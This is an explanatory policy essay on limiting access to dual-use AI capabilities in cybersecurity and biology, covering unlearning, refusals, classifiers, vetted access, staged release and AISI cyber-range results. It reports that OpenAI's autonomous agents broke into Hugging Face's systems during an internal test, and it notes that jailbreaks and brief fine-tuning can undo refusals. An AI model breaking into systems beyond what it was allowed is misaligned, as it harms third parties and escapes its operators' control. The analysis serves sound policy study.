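# Limiting access to dual-use AI capabilities: the policy case for capability-level controls

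## Dual-use capabilities and the points at which access can be limited

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI model that helps with both legitimate and seriously harmful work. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, because a model that finds flaws in large programs is as useful to an intruder as to the maintainer who wants to repair them. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped them build working exploits (code that turns a flaw into a break-in) for 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to publish repairs, but someone else with the same model could have kept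 the findings secret and used them to break into systems.

In virology, the same question can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone might ask this to design a vaccine or to alter a virus so that it evades the immune system, and nothing in the wording indicates which purpose the user has.

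How much a dual-use capability matters depends on its uplift, or how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already have. Developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy has a High level and a Critical level above it. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that family of models, classifies all three models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards fitted to each.

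### From training to use

A language model is at bottom a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters. In training, a program feeds the model text and adjusts the weights, step after step, so that the model predicts the next piece of text better. Whatever the text held about viruses or memory errors leaves its mark on the weights, and this is what people mean by the model's knowledge. The developer then shapes how the model behaves, puts filters around it and offers access to it. Access can be limited at seven points along this route:

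- In the training data, the developer can leave out dangerous material, a step known as data filtering. The model never learns what the filter caught, so the knowledge is missing from the start.
- In the weights, the developer can use unlearning, which changes an already trained model so that it loses, or appears to lose, a body of knowledge, or gradient routing, a form of training in which the type of data decides which parts of the model change. Gradient routing collects the knowledge in a part that the developer can delete, whereas unlearning often hides the knowledge and leaves it there.
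- Refusal training acts on the model's behaviour, by teaching it to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays.
- A classifier, a separate model, acts on the text going in and coming out, and blocks what it judges dangerous. It never touches the main model, so the knowledge stays there too.
- Account checks act on the customer, whose identity and purpose the developer examines before opening a model or an ability to them. The knowledge stays, and approved customers can reach it.
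- Staged release acts on timing: a small group gets the model first, and the developer widens access in steps. The knowledge stays in the model throughout.
- Withholding the weights acts on the file itself, which remains on servers that the developer controls while users send in requests. The knowledge stays, but outsiders cannot modify the model to get at it.

Data filtering and changes to the weights aim to remove the capability from the model, so that a cleverly worded request (a jailbreak) has nothing to bring out. The other measures leave the capability in place. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about refusal training and classifiers. OpenAI's practice supports it, since the company switches off its production classifiers when it tests the most a model can do in a cyberattack.

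OpenAI supplies GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, only to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports, citing the system card, that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. OpenAI changed what the model will answer and who may use it. When OpenAI tested both models' knowledge about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind refused 9.4%. With refusals counted as misses, Astra answered 63.3% correctly and Rosalind 78.3%. Since the weights are identical, the knowledge behind Rosalind's extra correct answers must have been in Astra as well.

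Unlearning is harder to classify. Wybitul notes that many unlearning methods mask knowledge without removing it, and Roland and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning, a short round of further training, restored the lost ability after a few examples. Anyone who claims to have removed knowledge from a model therefore needs a way to measure what remains.

Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record how well it predicts a given kind of text, say virology papers, at each step of its training. They then test the altered model on the same text, find the step at which the baseline did equally well, and divide that step by the baseline's full training length:

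compute ratio = (baseline training needed to match the altered model) ÷ (baseline's full training)

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the altered model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 on everything the model should keep and 0 on everything it should lack. The ratio measures how well the model predicts text, which is different from how well it performs a task in a laboratory or on a network.

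Refusal training, classifiers and account checks all depend on the developer withholding the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and Anderljung and Hazell (2023) observe in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that users with full access to a model could probably disable such measures. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could do this by deleting a few lines of code. A developer can tighten the rules on a model it hosts after problems appear, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell give this inability to recall a model as one reason for sometimes keeping high-risk systems closed.

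### Whole models, user accounts and single abilities

Restrictions also differ in how much they cover, and the broadest cover a whole model. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, to a selected group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that firms in China and Russia went without access, as did independent researchers who search other companies' code for flaws and live partly on the bounties. Because the restriction covered the entire model, everyone outside the programme was also unable to use it for work unrelated to security.

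A restriction can instead apply to the user account. Access control means rules that decide which users may use which models or abilities. Vetted access, which companies also call trusted access, limits use to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders works this way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the programme's first tier includes GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level cyber guardrails that apply to other customers. One approval covers a wide range of work, which OpenAI describes as running from code review to malware analysis and incident response.

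Capability-level controls are the narrowest option. They restrict one kind of ability and leave the rest of the model and the user's other access unchanged. Examples include a classifier that blocks only the writing of exploits and the deletion of virology knowledge from a model's weights. Developers can also make an ability available only to certain accounts. Wybitul sketches such a scheme for pathogen biology, in which basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

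### The dual-use dilemma

A developer that serves one model to everyone under one set of rules faces the dual-use dilemma, because strict rules will deny legitimate defenders some help and loose rules will give attackers some. Wybitul calls these errors over-refusals and under-refusals, and argues that interpreting requests better cannot fix them, because the harm from a grey-zone request depends on who is asking and why. The model has only the user's word for that, and an attacker can lie. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful request into innocent-looking ones that the model will answer.

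Safeguards on AI models can block both attackers and defenders. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Two months earlier, safeguards had hindered a defender, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems, and they turned out to be OpenAI's, running in an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face's staff wanted a leading commercial model to analyse the record of the attack, which held more than 17,000 events. This meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*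 (2026). The company added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the episode was not a fluke. The benchmark splits each of 430 tasks, built on existing software vulnerabilities, into three requests of rising risk. For example, the three requests for a flaw in the web programming language PHP are for an analysis that explains the mistake in the code, a proof of concept that proves the flaw is real by making PHP crash, and an exploit that gives the attacker remote control of the server.

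The researchers classed every request for analysis as safe and every request for an exploit as risky. They had three security experts grade the proofs of concept by how much more work it would take to turn them into an attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything.

Even with the whole task in front of them, two experts judging the same proof of concept agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82.4% of the time. The distinction does reflect a real difference, since the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced working exploits in 26 of 27 tasks when given a finished proof of concept of the riskiest grade, compared with 15 without it. The benchmark probably understates what defenders lose, because it treats all exploit-writing as misuse, although professional testers write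 exploits with the system owner's permission.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that refusal by topic is too crude for cybersecurity, and that developers should weigh each request along several dimensions of offensive and defensive value. This would reduce the errors, but developers still would not know who was making the request.

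### Least privilege

Computer security has an old rule for such situations, the principle of least privilege, which gives a user only the permissions that a task needs. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *least privilege*, describes restricting access "to the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". For instance, an account for making backups may run the backup program but not install software.

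Roland and colleagues apply the rule to AI models. An assistant that answers questions about train tickets does not need to write exploits or know advanced virology. A bank's security team does need exploit-writing, and a vaccine laboratory needs advanced virology. Each would receive a version of the model with its own capability profile, the set of abilities switched on in that version. Four sensitive fields, each on or off, give sixteen possible profiles.

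(Readers who go on to the security literature should know that "capability" has another meaning there. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use some object.)

Ordinary training mixes everything a model learns into the same weights, so a developer cannot easily lock one capability and leave another open, as an administrator can with files. A developer could train a separate model on separately filtered data for every profile. Roland and colleagues regard this as the gold standard, but it is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. That cost has prompted interest in methods that would produce many profiles from one training run. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one such method, which the company has not applied to any of its production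 models.

### Where the positions part

The leading developers defend restricting access, which they currently do mostly by account and by release stage. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said in December 2026 that the abilities that make a model good at finding and patching flaws also make it potentially useful for exploiting them. Rediff's *Why AI Models Need 'Extra Care' For Security And Sovereignty* (2026) reports that he pointed to a verification programme for cyber users as the company's better answer. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere would like to go further and remove the ability from the weights for those who do not need it, arguing that refusals and classifiers are hard to make robust without disrupting harmless requests.

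Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, draws the opposite lesson from the attack on his company. He told Fortune (2026) that attackers respect no guardrails, so defenders need the same abilities, and that open models are the fastest way to get those abilities to everyone, "not just the biggest companies".

Others want the state to have a say in who gets access. The US government already has some influence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began that release, at the government's request, with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls on states to regulate the uses that need public oversight, but warns that allied defenders will need the same capabilities that justify restriction. It therefore asks developers to preserve access for allied security agencies and operators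 of critical infrastructure even when general access shrinks.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If attackers can get an equally capable open-weight model within months, a restriction delays them only briefly and considerably hinders defenders. If the gap lasts, defenders may have time to repair the worst flaws. Vetting works only if it admits small hospitals and independent researchers as well as large firms, and a company or government has to decide who qualifies. Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits on capabilities are most justified where the potential harm is severe, other measures fall short and the restriction can be targeted. The last condition is the least certain for capability removal. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

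## Why developers expect to restrict more as models improve

Anthropic expects limits on access to tighten over time. In its July 2026 post on removing knowledge from models, Anthropic predicted that "the need to limit access to dual-use capabilities will increase" as models improve. The reasoning behind that prediction has four steps:

1. A model's dangerous abilities rise with its general ability.
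2. As they rise, more of the people who use the model could cause serious harm with it.
3. Refusal training and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, where a determined attacker may reach it, and they get in the way of harmless users.
4. The case for limiting access therefore grows with each more capable model.

Anthropic argues for the point about refusals and classifiers, and largely takes the link between general and dangerous ability for granted.

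Anderljung and Hazell reached much the same conclusion in 2023, when models could do far less, but they attached conditions to it. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone obtains a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences while the victims seek redress. Measures at the start of the chain tend to stop legitimate users as well as those who would do harm. They call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, so they prefer to act later in the chain where possible, for example by stopping fake images from spreading or by prosecuting their makers. Their three conditions for limiting a capability follow from this preference: the harm is severe, the alternatives are weak, and the restriction is targeted.

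Greater model capability mostly affects the first condition. It does not make a restriction better targeted, and whether other measures fall short depends on how well people defend themselves.

### A worked example

Invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose that a model can help with break-ins, and that its expected damage over a year is

expected damage = users × share who are malicious × chance of success × damage per success

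In this example, the chance of success is only what the model adds to an attacker's chance of succeeding. Open access brings in a million users, of whom one in 10,000 is malicious. Vetted access brings in 20,000, of whom one in 20,000 is malicious, because attackers occasionally steal an approved account or lie successfully. Legitimate users also prevent damage by finding and repairing flaws, and the vetted ones, mostly professionals, account for 40% of that benefit. A new model then raises the chance of success twentyfold, and both the damage per success and the benefit fivefold.

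| Invented figures, per year | Malicious users | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage | Benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, open | 100 | 0.1% | $10m | $1m | $10m | +$9m |
| Old model, vetted | 1 | 0.1% | $10m | $0.01m | $4m | +$4m |
| New model, open | 100 | 2% | $50m | $100m | $50m | −$50m |
| New model, vetted | 1 | 2% | $50m | $1m | $20m | +$19m |

Open access is the better policy for the old model, even though it lets in a hundred times as many attackers as vetting does. For the new model, open access does more harm than good and vetting is clearly better, although the users are no more malicious than before. Vetting now costs the excluded users $30 million of benefit instead of $6 million, but the damage it prevents has grown much faster, from about $1 million to $99 million.

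The example leaves out refusals and classifiers and simply assumes that damage outgrows benefit. Both matter a great deal to the result.

### Cyber ability and general ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the best evidence on how fast dangerous abilities grow. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer cannot prevent a model from learning to hack just by choosing not to teach it. Developers also sometimes teach the skill deliberately, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

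The rates of progress fit AISI's view. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At the earlier rate, the length would grow a little under threefold in a year, and at the later rate almost sixfold. For software engineering in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The two skills overlap, so one would expect similar rates if hacking ability came largely from programming ability.

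AISI's measure has since more or less reached its ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. Estimates at the high end were already uncertain because only six tasks were that long.

Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and places Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Developers can therefore predict from general progress that hacking ability will rise, but it is much harder to predict which model will bring the next jump.

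AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. A version from later in Mythos Preview's development finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. A developer that relies on testing a model once may therefore underestimate what it eventually releases.

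Neither range had anyone defending it, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI did not plant a route through it. The model starts with a network connection and no login details, and has to recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research department's Windows systems.

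In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range took five months to design and build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

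Besides running existing hacking tools, the two Astra models formed guesses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

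Going from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates the change, because a pass-or-fail test can make a gradual gain look sudden. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a strong model, with the best result on The Last Ones in an earlier comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A test with many separate challenges measures the change better. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That is still a very large gain from one model to the next.

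### Capability thresholds and ratings

Developers use capability thresholds to turn results like these into decisions. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models, and nine of those policies contained such thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

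OpenAI's cyber ratings rose from High to Critical during 2026. OpenAI had rated the GPT-5.6 models High. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, and said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Among its specialised models, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High and, in November, GPT-6 Cyber Critical.

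Alongside the Critical rating, OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra system card that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop its own ways to exploit them without anyone directing each step. OpenAI is judging its own product, but according to Constantin, AISI said its Zero Energy results were consistent with the Critical rating for both Astra models.

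The Critical level also covers a risk that the four-step argument leaves out, which is that a model able to break into well-protected systems unaided might do so without any malicious user. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Vetting customers would not reduce this risk. Because of it, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly inside the company, encrypted its saved versions and began to monitor everything it did.

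### From test results to real attacks

A model's success in a test is, by itself, weak evidence of how many people could use it to do serious harm. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no security staff watching the network. It also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature did not work properly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block.

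A real-world attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards, find a way into the network and evade anyone monitoring it. AISI itself makes this point in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that the results gave no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

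The test may also understate the danger. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. A larger budget, better software around the model or a human steering it could improve the results. Many real networks are also less secure than the simulated one. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

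AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the claim that more people could now cause serious harm is an inference. It is reasonable in cybersecurity, because if a model can do the research, write the tools and carry out the attack for $168, the person who starts it needs much less skill than before. But the inference assumes that the attacker could not get the same help from a model the restriction doesn't cover, and Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

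Figures on actual attacks support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Victims reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at noticing AI use, and a count of AI-assisted attacks does not measure how many would have failed without AI.

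The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 finds that AI makes attacks easier, faster and cheaper. It also finds that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: through internet-facing applications, phishing, remote services or the misuse of valid accounts. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections.

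This bears on Anderljung and Hazell's condition that restrictions are justified only if other measures fall short. If most break-ins exploit weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix, better maintenance would prevent many of them without denying anyone a model. Maintenance alone may not be enough, though, because Zero Energy's network already followed much of the standard advice and both Astra models still got through. Nobody has yet published a comparable test in which an alert security team defended the network.

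### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, 5.2% of those with AI models reached the main endpoint, compared with 6.6% of those without, so the trial found no sign that the models helped. However, if the groups were about equal in size, only about four people with AI models and five without them succeeded, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

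The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones have more knowledge. But laboratory work is difficult partly because it involves handling cells and equipment, which a chatbot can describe but not do. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, where a model can carry out every step itself. The steep rise in AISI's cyber results may therefore not predict a similar rise in biology.

Developers' biological thresholds distinguish between helping novices and helping experts. OpenAI's High level covers models that give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Its Critical level covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR describes, the lower threshold concerned help for people with basic technical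 training, and the higher one concerned help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

Anthropic has since adopted thresholds that it calls CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. It judged in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could considerably help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. This is consistent with the trial, which concerned novices, because a team with a laboratory and trained staff can use advice that a beginner could not follow. If the uplift goes mainly to such teams, the second step of the argument needs amending for biology, since the danger would come much more from a few capable groups becoming more capable than from a growing number of ordinary users.

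### How well refusals and classifiers hold up

The least disputed part of the argument is that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced-model developers, agrees and adds that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's refusals.

How much this matters depends on how often attackers succeed, and the safeguards have improved. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors them across conversations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without the safeguards OpenAI had on its public models at the time. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

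Even with a refusal rate of 91.5% per request, an attacker who tried ten times would get at least one answer from Astra about 59% of the time if each attempt were independent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure would be more than 99%. In practice, the attempts are not independent. An attacker can reuse a wording that works, which increases the risk, while a developer that notices repeated attempts can close the account. Much of the value of a refusal therefore depends on someone monitoring what the same user does next.

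The rate also doesn't measure how often harmless users are refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The closed models that refused every risky request in *CyberDualEval* also refused many safe ones. According to Fried, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a task, even if the work is unrelated to security. For customers who reach the model through their own software, a flagged task ends. Classifiers also add to running costs, because another model has to read the traffic.

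The invented example shows how good safeguards would have to be. Suppose that they cost legitimate users a tenth of the new model's benefit, and that the vetted users are spared them. Open access with safeguards then yields $45 million of benefit, less whatever damage gets through:

- If the safeguards stop 59% of attackers, $41 million of damage remains. The net gain is $4 million, and vetted access, at $19 million, is the better choice.
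- If they stop 91.5%, only $8.5 million remains. The net gain is $36.5 million, and open access is the better choice.
- The two policies come out equal when the safeguards stop 74%.

(These borrow OpenAI's two refusal rates for convenience. Refusing a share of requests is not the same as stopping that share of attackers.)

Good classifiers could therefore defeat the argument for vetting at a given level of capability, but they would have to improve with each rise in capability. If the next model made attacks ten times as damaging and brought no further benefit, the safeguards would have to stop 96.5% of attackers for open access to be as good as vetting again. In effect, Anthropic is predicting that safeguards will not keep up with that kind of growth without blocking a lot of harmless work. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is some evidence against this prediction, although it comes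 from the developer's own tests and from a period when the danger was also rising quickly.

### When defence improves too

One objection is that the same abilities help defenders, so more capable models need not favour attackers. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber helped to write exploits for Linux kernel flaws, of which 588 were previously unknown, and the company sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. AISI also reports that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws.

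The argument from rising capability fails if attack and defence gain equally. In the example, expected damage under open access grew a hundredfold, from $1 million to $100 million. If the benefit had also grown a hundredfold, open access would have produced a net gain of $900 million and vetted access $399 million, so open access would have remained the better policy, as it was with the old model. When damage grows a hundredfold in the example, vetting becomes the better choice only if the benefit grows less than 16.5 times.

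The case for tighter limits therefore needs a reason to think the gains are unequal. In cybersecurity, the best reason is probably timing. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, whereas a defender has to write a repair, distribute it and wait for everyone else to install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, but many are far from able to do this. Two sides with identical models could therefore have very different results for some months. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, but a much weaker one for keeping the restriction once the repairs are in place.

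The other main reason is the severity of the possible harm, which applies more to biology. A company can usually rebuild its systems after a break-in, but nobody can recall a released pathogen, and a vaccine that arrives a year later can't help those who have already died. An equal improvement in average outcomes may therefore not make up for a higher chance of the worst outcome. Anderljung and Hazell similarly accept that even fairly blunt restrictions can be worthwhile if the possible harm is severe enough.

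How much defensive benefit a restriction sacrifices depends on whom it excludes. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair weaknesses. In the example, the excluded users produced 60% of the defensive benefit, which is why vetting did so poorly when benefit and damage grew equally. If the vetted users had produced 90% of the benefit instead, vetting would have almost broken even after the same hundredfold growth, with $100 million of benefit lost and $99 million of damage avoided. A developer that can find and approve most of the people who do useful defensive work loses much less of that benefit by restricting access than one that approves only a few large firms.

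## Restricting by user and by release stage

Developers were releasing language models in stages long before the models could break into computer networks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had already trained and published a copy of the same size. The staged release delayed public access to a model of that size by nine months at most, and nobody knows whether it prevented any harm. It also gave OpenAI little control over who used the model, because anyone could download each version once it was public.

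The access programmes of 2026 keep the weights on the developer's servers, so the developer can choose the users as well as the date.

### Giving defenders the ability first

Policy researchers have proposed differential access as a way to restrict attackers without shutting out the people who repair flaws. Under this approach, the developer ensures that defenders get a powerful capability earlier than attackers, or in a stronger form. Besides restricting attackers, the developer has to help defenders use the capability, through early access, subsidies or finished products, because many organisations that need better defences have nobody who could use a raw model.

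The possible approaches run from open to closed:

- Promote access: the developer offers the ability to everyone and may subsidise the defenders it most wants to reach. This suits abilities that add little to what attackers already have.
- Manage access: the developer checks who its users are, gives different users different abilities and monitors what they do.
- Deny by default: only a handful of defenders get in. In one variant, nobody outside gets the model at all. Its operator, perhaps a government, uses it to attack other organisations' systems with their permission and tells them what it found.

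The more dangerous an ability is, the more tightly the developer should restrict access to it. When choosing which defenders get access, the developer considers how securely each defender could handle the ability and how many other people depend on its work. A large maker of operating systems does well on both counts. A small water company matters a great deal to its customers, but its network may be easy to break into, and an intruder could then use its approved account. It may be safer for a security firm to use the model on the water company's behalf.

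A head start is worth having because a repaired flaw is no use to an attacker who gets the same model later. How much it is worth depends on how fast people make repairs:

flaws left = flaws at the start × (1 − share repaired each month)^months

Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a set of programs, and that the maintainers get it six months before everyone else. If they repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 377 are left when attackers get the model. If they repair only 5% a month, 735 are left. Waiting a full year at the slower rate still leaves 540, so speeding up repairs achieves more here than prolonging the restriction. (The figures are invented, and they assume that attackers have nothing as good in the meantime and that users install the repairs.)

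Restricting access first also leaves the developer with more choices. A developer that starts with fifty organisations can add a hundred more if nothing goes wrong. If it starts with everyone and restricts access later, attackers keep whatever they found while access was open.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic adopted something close to a deny-by-default policy for Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups, which is the part of differential access that promotes defensive use.

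Anthropic's reason was that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. It argued that securing the world's software might take years, while models were likely to improve substantially within months.

The early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic described these flaws after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

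Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first and eventually make models as strong as Mythos Preview widely available. In the meantime, it gave more defenders access by extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, not by finding them. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 have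 so far been rated high or critical.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far. Taken at face value, that is about 7% of the flaws after roughly six months, which is slower than the slow case in the example. The real share may well be higher. The data come from only 33 organisations, which sorted their findings in different ways, and one patch can fix several flaws. Anthropic also thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times larger. But the figures fit Anthropic's account of the bottleneck, and they suggest that the partners needed help with repairs at least as much as they needed a better model.

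### One model with two sets of safeguards

Glasswing restricted a whole model, so outsiders lost access to it for all work, not just security work. Anthropic later reduced this problem by offering one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Punto Informatico reports that anyone can use Fable 5.1 with its cyber restrictions switched on, while Mythos 5.1 is for verified users.

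The public can use the stronger model for programming, research and writing, but not for some security work. This is a capability-level control that varies by account. The public version's safeguards matter more than safeguards did under Glasswing, because anyone can try to jailbreak Fable, whereas outsiders had no way to send requests to Mythos Preview.

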